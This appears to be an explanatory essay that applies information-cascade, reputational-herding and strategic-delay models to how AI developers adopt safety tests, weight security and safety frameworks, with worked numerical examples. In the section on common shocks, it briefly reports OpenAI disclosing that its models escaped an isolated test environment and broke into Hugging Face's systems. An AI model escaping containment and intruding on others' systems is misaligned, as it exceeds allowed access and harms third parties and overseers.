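# How herding and wait-and-see behavior shape the spread of safety practices among AI developers

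## Safety practices at AI companies and the reasons one company follows another

The companies that build the most capable AI models largely decide for themselves how carefully to test and guard them. A model that can debug software and explain laboratory methods may also help someone break into a hospital's network or grow a pathogen, and its developer is usually the first who can find out. Since 2023, several developers have adopted practices meant to catch such dangers before they cause harm. No law required the first of them to do so, and each practice takes money, staff and time that a competitor can put into a better product.

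When a company has a new model almost ready for release, its safety staff may ask for two more weeks to test whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The managers can run the test and delay the release, wait to see whether a competitor's test finds anything and whether that competitor loses customers, or do whatever most of the industry does. They face the same choice when the staff ask for better protection of the model against theft, or for a public promise to stop under certain conditions. Each company's decision changes what the others see and what they stand to lose, so one early adopter might bring in the whole industry. The companies might also all settle on a weaker rule than their own statements about the danger call for.

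*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies that had published a policy on severe risks by December 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build the strongest publicly available models, and a new release from any of them puts pressure on the other two. Meta and xAI train general-purpose models for many of the same users and are trying to catch up. Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA also train models, but much of their AI business is selling computing power or chips to the others. Cohere of Canada, Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and the American coding start-up Magic are smaller or serve narrower markets. The list has no Chinese developers, although companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek release models only some months behind the leaders. A company's distance from the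 frontier affects its reasons for following others. OpenAI is worse off when Anthropic moves faster, while Naver mostly just learns from what Anthropic does.

### Three groups of practices, their costs and their visibility

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, frames the question as what a model can enable a particular actor, or in some cases the model itself, to do. The simplest tests are lists of questions that a computer can grade, while others need people. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the leading developers' association, the Frontier Model Forum, describes a simulation in which novices work through the core steps of a stand-in for a biological attack, some with the model and some without. The difference between the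 two groups' success rates measures what the model adds.

Computer-graded tests cost a large developer very little. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the fees for running Stanford's HELM, a broad set of such tests from 2022, at $85 to $10,926 per model. Testing agents, which are models that work through long tasks with tools, costs more. *More compute, more capability*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the cap on an agent's computing budget changes the capability that testers measure, so a test with a low cap can miss a dangerous skill. Realistic test material is also expensive. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), a customer asked the testing company EquiStamp for a hacking test that would use unpublished software flaws, and one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Tests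 also become outdated quickly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests expected to stay hard for years now become too easy for models within months.

Time and chips probably matter more than any of these sums. Chips running a safety experiment cannot serve customers or train the next model at the same time. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, builds an economic model of this conflict and cites Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", for which demand has historically exceeded capacity. Gan's baseline assumes that safety research gets 5 percent of the chips, but nobody has measured the real share across the industry. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model, down from weeks.

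Outsiders mostly know an evaluation through the report the developer chooses to publish. Five of the twelve companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon) have worked with METR on pilot risk assessments, but such access is voluntary. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that as a tester "you have to stay on their good side". A rival can read the score but cannot easily learn how hard the staff tried to bring out the model's abilities.

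Weight security protects a model's parameters, the file of numbers produced by training, against theft. Anyone who copies the file has the model and can train away its safeguards. Eleven of the twelve policies that METR compared cover weight security. It requires security engineers and special equipment, and it makes researchers' daily work harder by restricting their access to the models. Outsiders see almost none of this, because a company cannot describe its defenses in detail without helping attackers, and when the defenses work, nothing happens. Companies occasionally give an outsider access. In a review from March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

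A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do at set danger levels. Anthropic calls its own a Responsible Scaling Policy. The central device is the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model can do X, the company will have safeguard Y in place or stop. The level of ability that requires Y is called a capability threshold. By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks set such thresholds, and eight include conditions under which the company would halt development.

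A safety framework is easy to write but may be very hard to follow when a strong new model crosses a threshold and competitors are close behind. Anyone can read the framework, but checking whether the company follows it is much harder. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management and found a median score of 18 percent. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they also found companies using phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" about drastic steps such as a pause, so outsiders cannot tell afterwards whether a company broke its promise.

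### Five reasons to act alike

Firms in every industry imitate each other. *Why do firms imitate each other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) divides the explanations into two groups: a firm follows others because it believes they know more, or because it wants to keep level with a rival. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2011), which covers how policies spread between countries, lists four theories, based on expert norms, pressure from the powerful, competition and learning. This section separates five reasons AI companies adopt similar practices, because learning what a rival chose differs from learning how the choice turned out, and because companies sometimes act alike without any of them following another.

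A company may copy another's safety practice because it infers from the other's choice that the practice is worthwhile. Each company has some evidence of its own about whether a practice is worth adopting, which economists call its private signal. A small developer with no biologists on staff may reason that Google DeepMind has far better evidence, so if Google DeepMind tests its models for biological weapons risks, the tests must be worth running. The same reasoning can discourage a practice, because other companies may treat a respected company's decision to do without it as evidence against it. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites a case from medicine in which patients turned down good donor kidneys because earlier patients on the waiting list had turned them down.

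In strategic delay, or wait-and-see, a company holds off to learn how things went for whoever acted first: whether the tests found anything, how long the release slipped, whether customers minded. Its own models go out untested in the meantime, but waiting can also save it money. The price of running a model at a given level of performance falls ninefold to 900-fold a year, according to the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, so a developer a year behind the leaders should pay far less for the same test runs. Bikhchandani and colleagues expect too much waiting because whoever goes first gives the others useful knowledge without being paid for it. All this assumes that the results become public, and for weight security few do.

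The payoff of some safety practices depends on how many other companies adopt them. A company that spends two weeks on tests while nobody else does loses two weeks to every competitor, but if they all test, none loses ground. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players of a race game adjusted to their opponent's last move and took the unsafe option more often when they were behind. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) similarly interprets Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that the company will let in outside evaluators unilaterally, but wants the rest of any slowdown to cover the whole industry. However, a company may also gain more by continuing at full speed as more rivals slow down, in which case early adopters make others less likely to follow.

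A company may adopt a safety practice to win approval, even if it doesn't believe the practice works. DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of their 1983 article, argue that organizations in the same field become alike through coercive, mimetic and normative pressure. Broadly, these pressures come from those they depend on, from the example of others when the right course is unclear, and from shared professional standards. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* describes how Powell used to see colorfully dressed students change into muted business clothes before job interviews. AI companies similarly seek approval from business customers, researchers they want to hire and governments. Stelling and colleagues cite research that developers often respond to public ratings, particularly where reputation affects hiring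 or dealings with regulators. Because these groups judge companies by what they can see, the desire for approval should favor published frameworks over less visible measures such as server room locks. It does not always make companies alike, though. Barnett, Xiao and Zhou, in *Competition or Imitation?*, contrast DiMaggio and Powell's view with the view that competition makes organizations differ, and a developer may well want customers to see it as more careful than its competitors.

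Finally, a common shock such as a law, a deadline or an accident can move all companies at once. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act asks its signatories to define tiers of risk. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and every developer read the same news. *Transnational diffusion* notes that scholars define the spread of a policy as a consequence of interdependence. By that definition, companies that each react to the same law have not spread anything to one another. The distinction is less clear for Senate Bill 53, which requires a kind of document that several companies had already published voluntarily. The early adopters may therefore have influenced the later ones through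 the law.

### What each reason predicts

Similar behavior alone reveals little about why companies act alike. *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?* studies Japanese soft-drink makers, which launch new drinks at around the same time and copy each other's product lines far more than American makers do. This pattern is equally consistent with firms trying to soften competition and firms trying to avoid doing their own research. The reasons for copying lead to different predictions about when companies will adopt a safety practice, which parts of it they will copy, and what will happen if one of them drops it.

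| Reason | Timing | Content | Later abandonment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference from rivals' choices | Soon after one or two respected companies move, before any results | Whatever is visible in the leader's choice, with little adjustment | Sudden and shared, after modest new evidence or a leader's reversal |
| Waiting for rivals' results | A pause, then adoption once results come out; none if they stay secret | A corrected version that leaves out what failed | Rare; follows bad results |
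| Payoff depends on how many adopt | Slow up to some number of adopters, then fast | About as strict as the nearest rivals | One exit sets off others; companies name competitors as the reason |
| Approval | When customers, recruits or governments are paying attention | Similar titles and headings, strong where visible and thin elsewhere | Quiet: the name stays and the substance shrinks |
| Common shock | Around the date of the law or event, whoever has adopted before | Close to the legal text or the lesson of the accident | When the law changes or memory fades; one rival's exit has little effect |

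Any of the five reasons can lead several companies to adopt a practice within a few months, so the timing column helps only if one knows what happened just before. It is easier to tell the reasons apart when a company abandons a practice. If a leading company drops its promise to halt development, rivals that keep theirs because a statute requires it should not change course, while those that inferred the promise's value from the leader, or that could keep it only while the leader was under the same constraint, should waver. New public evidence that the practice prevents harm would then separate these last two groups, because it should reassure a company that doubted the practice but would not help one that always believed in it and fears falling behind competitors.

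Real companies will have several of these reasons at once, and what they write about their motives is also meant to win approval. Most of the dates on record are publication dates, which may be months later than the decisions themselves. Almost no dates are on record for weight security.

### Herds and information cascades

A herd is a run of decision-makers who all make the same choice, whatever the reason. An information cascade is a herd in which each member rationally ignores its own evidence because of what earlier members chose.

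Two neighboring restaurants are both empty at six o'clock, and each couple that arrives has a friend's tip about which is better. The first couple's tip favors the one on the left, so they eat there. The second couple have heard the same and join them. The third couple's tip favors the one on the right, but they see two tables taken on the left, reckon that two tips outweigh one, and go left too. This starts a cascade, in which every later couple also goes left, whatever they have heard. By eight o'clock thirty people are eating on the left, all on the strength of the first two couples' tips.

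The left-hand restaurant would look just as full if the kitchen on the right had closed for the night, or if all fifteen couples had independently heard good things about the left. Those would be herds without a cascade, and they would respond differently to news. Bikhchandani and colleagues call cascades fragile because the people in them know how little evidence the cascade is based on, so one favorable public review of the right-hand restaurant may be enough to send the next couple there. The same review would make no difference if the kitchen had closed.

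## Herding models: how the first few choices can settle the rest

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) sets out the standard model of an information cascade. People decide one after another whether to adopt something of uncertain value, and each sees what the earlier ones chose but not why. The paper's examples include teenagers, doctors and journal referees, but the model fits AI companies deciding on a safety practice well enough to apply to them too.

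### Five companies and one practice

Suppose companies are deciding whether to run novice trials, the kind of simulated biological attack that the Frontier Model Forum describes. The trials are equally likely to be worth the weeks they take or not, and the answer is the same for every company. Each company has one private signal, such as a small pilot study or the opinion of its own biologists, that is right with probability p = 0.7. Anthropic decides first, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon (the order and the signals are invented).

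Anthropic has only its own signal, so it runs the trials if the signal is favorable and skips them otherwise. OpenAI can therefore infer Anthropic's signal from its choice. If Anthropic runs the trials and OpenAI's signal is also favorable, OpenAI runs them too. If OpenAI's signal is unfavorable, the two signals cancel out, and OpenAI tosses a coin.

Google DeepMind moves next. If Anthropic and OpenAI made opposite choices, their signals cancel and Google DeepMind relies on its own, just as Anthropic did. Suppose instead that both ran the trials and Google DeepMind's biologists advise against them. Two adoptions are about three times as likely if the trials are worthwhile as if they aren't. One unfavorable signal offsets only part of that evidence, so Google DeepMind still puts the chance that the trials are worthwhile at 57 percent and runs them against its biologists' advice. Meta learns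 nothing from Google DeepMind's choice, because Google DeepMind would have run the trials whatever its biologists had advised. Meta is therefore in the same position and copies too, as do Amazon and every company after it.

If the trials really are worthwhile, Anthropic runs them with probability 0.7. OpenAI then follows if its signal is favorable (0.7), or if its signal is unfavorable and the coin comes up yes (0.15). Both companies therefore run the trials with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595, and both skip them with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. They split in the remaining 21 percent of cases (p(1 − p)). So a cascade has begun after two companies 79 percent of the time, and after four companies 96 percent of the time. Each split puts the next two companies in the position that Anthropic and OpenAI started from, so the ratio of right to wrong cascades stays the same. The eventual cascade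 is right with probability 0.595/0.79, or about 75 percent. The general formula is p(p+1)/[2(1−p+p²)]. The group therefore ends up skipping worthwhile trials about one time in four, and by symmetry, when trials aren't worth their cost, it ends up running them equally often.

| Accuracy of each signal | Cascade begun after two companies | Eventual cascade is right | Majority of twelve pooled signals is right |
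|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 76% | 63% | 75% |
| 70% | 79% | 75% | 92% |
| 80% | 84% | 86% | 99% |

A company whose signal is 70 percent accurate would be right 70 percent of the time if it ignored the others. Copying raises that by about five percentage points, while pooling the evidence of twelve companies would raise it by 22. With 60 percent signals, copying adds only three points, because a cascade starts almost as quickly when the evidence is poor as when it is good. In their later survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that watching others' choices always yields less than half the gain of full sharing.

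The order of the signals can matter more than how many are favorable. If the first two of twelve companies have favorable signals and the other ten have unfavorable ones, all twelve run the trials. If two of those ten had chosen first, all twelve would have skipped the trials.

### Respected first movers and early advice

So far all the companies have had equally good evidence, but a slightly better-informed leader can make the followers worse off. Suppose that Anthropic's signal is right 72 percent of the time and everyone else's 70 percent. OpenAI no longer tosses a coin when its own signal disagrees with Anthropic's choice. It copies Anthropic, as does everybody else, so the whole industry relies on one signal and is right 72 percent of the time. If Anthropic's signal were right only 68 percent of the time, OpenAI would follow its own, later companies could learn from both choices, and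 the group would end up right about 80 percent of the time.

According to the survey, judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority to avoid this problem, and some present-day courts, including those of the US Navy, do something similar. AI companies have no such rule, and the best-informed company may well move first because it has the least to learn from waiting. A trusted first mover can also be a good influence. Bikhchandani and colleagues advise anyone who wants to introduce a useful practice to work on the best-informed early mover. By this logic, a campaigner who wants every developer to run novice trials should spend most of her time on the company whose biologists the others respect most, at least if she is right that the trials are useful.

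Early public advice has the same effect as a respected leader. If a government institute publishes a verdict on novice trials before any company has decided, and the verdict is right 72 percent of the time, every company follows it, and their choices reveal none of their own evidence. The group is then right 72 percent of the time, instead of the 75 percent it would have reached without the advice. A verdict that is right 95 percent of the time would help. Once a cascade has begun, even a weak public report can only improve the group's decisions, because the companies' choices no longer reveal any evidence that the report could suppress.

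### Why a long herd can break on one report

Eleven companies in a cascade, like the thirty diners in the left-hand restaurant, are relying on the evidence of the first two. Suppose a new study finds the trials useless, and such studies are right only 60 percent of the time. A company whose own biologists are also skeptical now puts the chance that the trials are worthwhile at 47 percent, down from 57, and skips them. A company with favorable evidence still runs them. Each company's choice again depends on its own evidence, and a few skeptical companies in a row can start a herd that skips the trials.

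The 1992 paper gives the example of oat bran, which suddenly became popular after early reports that it lowers cholesterol. A contrary study ended the fad, and a later study suggested that oat bran was moderately effective after all. Developers could likewise abandon a safety practice that spread through copying if one well-known developer reported that a year of tests had found nothing, even though that result may be weak evidence about the next model.

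Suspicion alone that circumstances have changed can also end a herd. Bikhchandani and colleagues analyze a case where the right choice has a 5 percent chance of changing after the hundredth decision. Even with signals that are 90 percent accurate, the herd reverses at least 9 percent of the time, so behavior changes nearly twice as often as the right choice does. AI companies have reason to suspect a change with every new generation of models. A test that was pointless for last year's model may be essential for this year's, and a useful test can become pointless when it gets too easy.

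If OpenAI slightly overrates its own evidence and follows it when it should toss a coin, later companies can infer its signal, and the group's chance of being right rises from 75 to 81 percent. A company that decides late but has much better evidence than its predecessors can also break a wrong cascade, because it too relies on its own evidence when the others would not.

### Sharing evidence and sharing results

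If companies published their pilot studies along with their decisions, each study would add to the shared evidence even when the company that ran it followed the majority. Contrary studies would accumulate and correct a bad start, and with enough companies the group would almost certainly reach the right answer. But a little openness is not enough to prevent lasting mistakes. In an extension of the model in the survey, each decision-maker also learns the private signal of the one just before, and wrong cascades still form and can last forever.

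People can learn things from results that they cannot learn from watching each other's choices. In a New Mexico village that the 1992 paper describes, the share of 84 growers who planted a new hybrid corn rose from none in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, because it yielded three times as much as the old seed. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3 percent, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. But results exist only for what somebody has tried. If the first two developers skip novice trials and the rest copy them, nobody will have results that could correct the mistake. The survey describes a similar trap with two options, in which a group that finds the first one satisfactory never tries the other, although it may be twice as good. Developers who find that cheap question lists work tolerably well may likewise never learn what they would have found in an expensive trial.

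Companies also have to pay for their private signals, which makes herding worse. If a pilot study costs anything at all, OpenAI will not commission one after Anthropic has decided, because if the two companies' evidence is equally good, a result that contradicts Anthropic's decision would at most leave OpenAI undecided. Everyone then copies Anthropic, and the industry ends up only as well informed as one company. Real pilots are expensive, and small developers that can barely afford biologists probably come closest to this case.

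Followers also can't see every choice, because companies announce the safety frameworks they publish but usually keep quiet when they consider one and decide against it. If followers could see only adoptions and had no idea how many companies had already decided, a herd against a practice could not start. But in an industry this small, everyone knows who has said nothing for two years and can draw conclusions from that silence.

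### Having a framework and deciding what it says

Yes-or-no choices hide how sure people are. A company that is 57 percent convinced publishes a framework just like one that is 95 percent convinced, and others cannot tell them apart. If companies instead chose how many weeks to test, with more convinced companies testing longer, the number of weeks would reveal each company's evidence almost exactly. Later companies could combine all the earlier evidence, and nobody would have to ignore their own. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, conjectures that this typically holds when choices can vary as finely as the evidence and payoffs change smoothly. He adds that real choices are often coarser. Machines, for example, come in only a few sizes.

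Adding a few options may be worse than adding none. Suppose a developer chooses between no framework, a framework full of phrases like "as appropriate", and a strict one. The cost of a mistake grows with the square of its size, and the worst mistake costs 1. If the developer's evidence is right 70 percent of the time, following it to either extreme costs 0.3 on average, while the middle option costs 0.25 whichever extreme is right. The developer therefore picks the middle whatever its evidence suggests, so the others learn nothing from its choice and pick the middle too. Five grades instead of three would cut the typical error by more than half, from 0.5 to under 0.2 on this scale. An industry can therefore settle on vague frameworks even if every company wants to get it right. The result is sensitive to the numbers, because a company whose evidence is right more than 75 percent of the time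 would choose an extreme.

Cascade theory thus predicts that AI companies will herd more on having a safety framework than on what it says, because having one is a visible yes-or-no choice, while the height of a threshold or the effort behind a test can vary by degrees. METR found that some of the twelve published frameworks lack thresholds or conditions for a halt. These gaps fit the prediction, but they would also appear if companies wanted to look responsible without binding themselves. However, companies could also herd on the parts of the content that are yes-or-no choices, such as whether to promise a halt at all. And rivals can learn from a graded choice only if they can see the grade, which they mostly cannot for weight security or for how hard the testers tried.

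Banerjee's model shows that people can herd even when their options are finely graded. People choose among infinitely many options, only one of which is right, and choosing one close to it earns nothing. Some have a private signal about which option is right, which may be false, and the others have none. Once two people in a row have chosen the same option, the next person follows them even if her own signal favors another. If half of the people have a signal and 30 percent of the signals are right, Banerjee's formula gives a 54 percent chance that nobody ever finds the right option, however many people take part. With the same signals, if twelve people chose independently, there would be an 86 percent chance that at least one of them found it. Banerjee therefore suggests keeping the first few people from seeing one another's choices. For AI companies, this would mean trying different ways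 to test for a new danger at the same time before comparing results.

Economists still argue about how much it matters to herding that choices can be graded rather than all-or-nothing. In *On the Robustness of Herds*, Chari and Kehoe (2002) acknowledge that herds disappear from the basic model when investors can choose any amount to invest. But they maintain that this objection is not devastating once the models no longer fix the order in which investors move.

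### Copying to protect a reputation

In a cascade, a company copies because it expects the others to be right. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argue that managers may also imitate each other's investments against their own information because they worry about their standing in the labor market. In their model, two managers decide one after the other. Each is either smart and receives informative signals, or dumb and receives pure noise, and neither knows which he is. Employers judge the two managers by their choices and by how the investment turned out.

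In this model, smart managers see parts of the same truth, so their signals tend to be more alike than those of dumb managers. If the later manager contradicts the earlier one, employers therefore suspect that at least one of them is dumb. If he follows the earlier one and the investment fails, both look unlucky. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in lecture slides on *Reputational Herding*, sums up the motive as "Share the blame".

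Scharfstein and Stein believed that managers would not herd without this similarity between smart managers' signals. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this is true only in a special case, roughly when success and failure are equally likely at the outset. If the investment looks even slightly promising beforehand and the first manager invests, success is still more likely than failure even after the second manager gets an unfavorable signal. Because he wants to be seen to have predicted correctly, he may invest even if the owners, given the same information, would not. This makes reputational herding far more common than the original paper implied.

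An AI company's head of safety faces similar incentives. If she skips novice trials that every competitor runs, and someone later uses the company's model in an attack, she will have to defend a choice no competitor made. If nobody runs them, she can point to common practice. Concern for reputation can therefore sustain a good practice or its absence. Severe harms are rare, so her employer may wait years for an outcome to judge her by, and until then can only compare her with her peers. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, a study of company decision-makers in general, finds in its model that people with a high reputation herd less, partly because they can better withstand a bad outcome. It also finds that herding is more likely when experts have highly correlated information. Copying would therefore appeal more to a newcomer's head of safety than to a celebrated one, and more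 in a field where everyone consults the same few specialists.

### Twelve companies that talk, revise and compete

The basic model assumes a long queue of strangers who each decide once, while the AI industry has a dozen or so relevant companies. Cascades can still form in a group that small, since four decisions are usually enough to start one, but they reduce accuracy less. If only three frontier developers matter and each has a signal that is right 70 percent of the time, the last to decide is right 74 percent of the time, against 78 percent if all three pooled their evidence. The loss becomes serious only when many companies have independent evidence that goes unused.

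These companies also talk to each other through an industry association, and staff who move between them take along what they know about unpublished test results. If such conversations convey actual evidence, the industry comes closer to the 92 percent in the table than to the 75 percent. But people usually pass on one or two reasons for a decision instead of everything they know, and a company may not want to tell a rival that its tests went badly. According to the survey, wrong cascades persist even if a small payment would buy a full account of a predecessor's reasoning, because at some point copying without asking becomes the better choice.

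The companies' evidence overlaps as well. Their biologists read the same papers, and several companies have worked with METR. If all their signals came from one source, herding would lose no information, since there would be nothing left to pool, and the industry would be right exactly as often as that source. Twelve adoptions would then provide only as much evidence as one signal. People often treat what they hear from several others as independent when it all goes back to the same evidence. In models that include this error, herds grow more confident with each adopter, whether or not they are right, and become harder to break. A regulator would make the same mistake by treating twelve published frameworks as twelve independent judgments that frameworks work.

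The finding that a wrong herd lasts forever applies least well to AI companies, because they revise their practices. The survey describes a model by Caplin and Leahy in which firms keep receiving private news about their projects, watch each other and can quit at any time. No firm quits for a while, then many quit at nearly the same time, and the firms eventually make the right choice. A company that already runs novice trials could plausibly follow this path, because it learns something from each trial, but a company that never started them doesn't get that information. Companies are therefore likely to drop needless practices more reliably than they adopt useful ones they lack.

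Companies also differ in what a practice is worth to them. A weeks-long trial may suit OpenAI but make no sense for Naver. The more their situations differ, the less they can learn from each other's choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues expect cascades to be less common and to start later when companies differ in this way.

How easily a herd breaks depends on why the companies follow one another. In the basic model, a company's choice does not affect what other companies gain from their own choices. If OpenAI instead gains even slightly from matching Anthropic, it copies Anthropic when their signals conflict, and the whole industry again relies on a single signal. More importantly, a herd based on competition becomes harder to break as it grows, whereas an information cascade stays as fragile as it was after the second company joined.

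## Waiting models: why each company may prefer that another go first

The cascade model assumes that companies decide in a fixed order, but real companies choose when to act, and many would rather let a competitor pay for the first trial. *Asymmetric information, information externalities, and efficiency* (Hendricks and Kovenock, 1989) analyzes this problem for oil companies that lease neighboring tracts of seabed. If one company drills, the other learns for free whether its own tract is likely to hold oil. Each therefore prefers that the other go first, though neither can wait forever because the leases usually expire after five years. Drilling records suggest that many companies do wait.

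### A worked example

Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI are each considering novice trials, and neither has any private evidence about them. In this example, with invented numbers, the trials cost a company 1 and have a one-half chance of working, in which case they bring it 3. Each company can adopt them in either of two periods, and anything it gains in the second counts for 0.9 as much. If either company adopts in the first period, both find out whether the trials work; otherwise neither does.

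If Anthropic adopts at once, its expected gain is ½ × 3 − 1 = 0.5. If it waits and OpenAI adopts, Anthropic learns the result and copies the trials only if they work, for an expected gain of 0.9 × ½ × (3 − 1) = 0.9. If both wait, Anthropic learns nothing. Adopting in the last period is then still better than never adopting, but the expected gain is only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

So Anthropic would wait if it were sure that OpenAI was about to adopt, and adopt if it were sure that OpenAI would wait. One company could always lead and the other follow, but nothing about two identical companies determines which. In the symmetric equilibrium, where both behave alike, each adopts at once with a probability q that leaves the other indifferent between adopting and waiting:

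0.5 = 0.9q + 0.45(1 − q)

Subtracting 0.45 from both sides gives 0.05 = 0.45q, so q = 1/9. Each company waits with probability 8/9, and the chance that both wait is 64/81, or 79 percent.

With n companies, each is indifferent between adopting and waiting when there is a 1/9 chance that at least one of the others adopts. If each adopts with probability q, this requires (1 − q)^(n−1) = 8/9, so the probability that none adopts is (8/9)^(n/(n−1)). With six companies, each adopts with a probability of 2.3 percent, and there is an 87 percent chance that none does.

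The companies gain nothing from this waiting. Each is indifferent between going first and waiting, so its expected payoff is 0.5, the same as if it could not observe its rival. If they had agreed that Anthropic would go first, Anthropic would still get 0.5 and OpenAI would get 0.9.

The result depends heavily on how much a company loses by waiting. If a company lost 1 percent of the value by waiting one period, instead of 10 percent, nobody would move 98 percent of the time. If it lost half, both companies would adopt immediately. But a company counts only its own losses. If someone uses an untested model to make a weapon in the meantime, most of the harm falls on other people, so companies will wait longer than the public would want.

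### How the waiting ends

Companies in the example learn from results, but those in the model in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) see only whether others have invested. Some companies have an opportunity to invest, and the more companies have one, the better the prospects for all. For an AI company, the opportunity might be a pilot study that went well. A company that invests shows that it had an opportunity, which is good news for the others, so those that also have one may wait to see how many invest.

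If fewer companies move than expected, those still waiting become more pessimistic. Once the investment no longer looks profitable, nobody invests, even if it is worthwhile, and no further news arrives. If more companies move than expected, the rest see little reason to keep waiting and follow at once. With many companies, a quiet period therefore ends in either a surge or a collapse. Adding more companies to an already large group only increases the number that delay. Chamley and Gale also found that the collapse occurs when companies can react to each other very quickly, and that herding disappears when they react slowly. When reactions are slow, a company loses more by waiting, so more companies with good news act on it immediately.

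According to Ohio State University's lecture notes on Chamley and Gale, a large group of patient companies almost never adopts a useless practice, because no company moves in earnest until it is nearly sure the practice is useful. The group is more likely to abandon a useful one.

A collapse can also happen with only two companies. In Hendricks and Kovenock's model, each oil company has its own seismic survey and takes the other's inactivity as a sign that its survey was poor. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI each give novice trials a 30 percent chance of working. Each then does a pilot study with good but not excellent results, which raises its estimate to 40 percent. Adoption is worthwhile above one third, so either company would adopt if it were alone. But a rival with an excellent pilot would adopt at once, so each waits to see whether the other does. Suppose excellent pilots happen 40 percent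 of the time if the trials work and 10 percent of the time if they don't. When neither company moves, each concludes that the other's pilot was not excellent, lowers its estimate to 31 percent, and drops the trials. If they had compared their pilots, they would have put the chance at 51 percent and adopted.

A company with better evidence has less to learn by waiting. If Anthropic were 90 percent sure that the trials work, adopting at once would be worth 1.7 and waiting for OpenAI's result 1.62, even if OpenAI were certain to adopt. At any chance above 83 percent, Anthropic would go first. Zhang (1997), in *Strategic Delay and the Onset of Investment Cascades*, models companies that know how good their own evidence is but not how good the others' is. As Bikhchandani and colleagues describe the equilibrium, the better a company's evidence, the less time it is willing to wait. When the best-informed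 company acts, the others realize that its evidence is better than theirs and copy it immediately. So a long delay ends in a sudden cascade based on one company's evidence. Cartwright (2015), in *Strategic delay and information cascades*, showed that this cascade arises only if the cost of investing is relatively extreme, though the delay remains.

In Zhang's model, companies choose between two investments, so one with strong evidence for either acts early. With safety practices, outsiders can usually see when a company adopts a practice but not when it decides against one. If Google DeepMind had excellent evidence that novice trials are useless, it would do nothing, and outsiders couldn't distinguish it from a company that was still waiting. The first movers are therefore likely to be the best-informed of the companies that favor the practice, and their example may make it look better than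 it is.

Companies that act within a short time of each other have not necessarily ignored their own evidence. In Gul and Lundholm's *Endogenous Timing and the Clustering of Agents' Decisions* (1995), decisions cluster even though the group uses its information efficiently. The company with the most extreme evidence acts first, and by then it can infer something about the next company's evidence from the time that has passed. But Bikhchandani and colleagues note that with more than two companies, only the last two act close together in this model. If five companies adopted novice trials in the same month, a cascade or a common shock would explain it better than this model would.

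### Waiting for news and waiting for a volunteer

A company may have reason to wait even if it has no rivals. Suppose a government institute will publish a study next year that settles whether novice trials work. With the numbers above, a company gets 0.9 by waiting for the study and 0.5 by adopting now. Economists call this advantage the option value of waiting. The company should adopt now only if working trials would bring more than 11 times their cost. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) shows that investing in an irreversible project as soon as the benefits exceed the costs is a mistake, and that under reasonable assumptions it may be best to wait until the benefits are twice the costs. The harder a decision is to reverse, the stronger the case for waiting. A company can stop running novice trials next year without much trouble, but withdrawing a public promise to halt development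 is embarrassing, so option value is a better reason to delay the promise than the trials.

The economist Robert Pindyck, who developed much of this theory with Avinash Dixit, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about the cost of a project such as a nuclear power plant. The prices of labor and materials change whether or not the company builds, so it can learn about them by waiting. But it learns how much time and effort the plant takes only by building it. An AI company can wait for chip prices to fall, but it can't find out what novice trials would reveal about its models unless somebody runs them. Strategic delay arises only from the second kind of uncertainty.

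In other cases, a single company's action is enough for everybody. The book *Rational Herds* gives the example of a hot room where everyone wants the window open but nobody wants to stand up in front of the others. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this kind of situation as a game. Everyone receives a benefit b if at least one person volunteers, and each volunteer bears a cost c. In the symmetric equilibrium, each of n people volunteers with probability 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), and nobody does with probability (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If the cost is half the benefit, nobody volunteers 25 percent of the time in a group of two and 44 percent of the time in a group of six. AI companies face this problem when one of them could write a test that all could use, or warn a government about a danger that affects them all.

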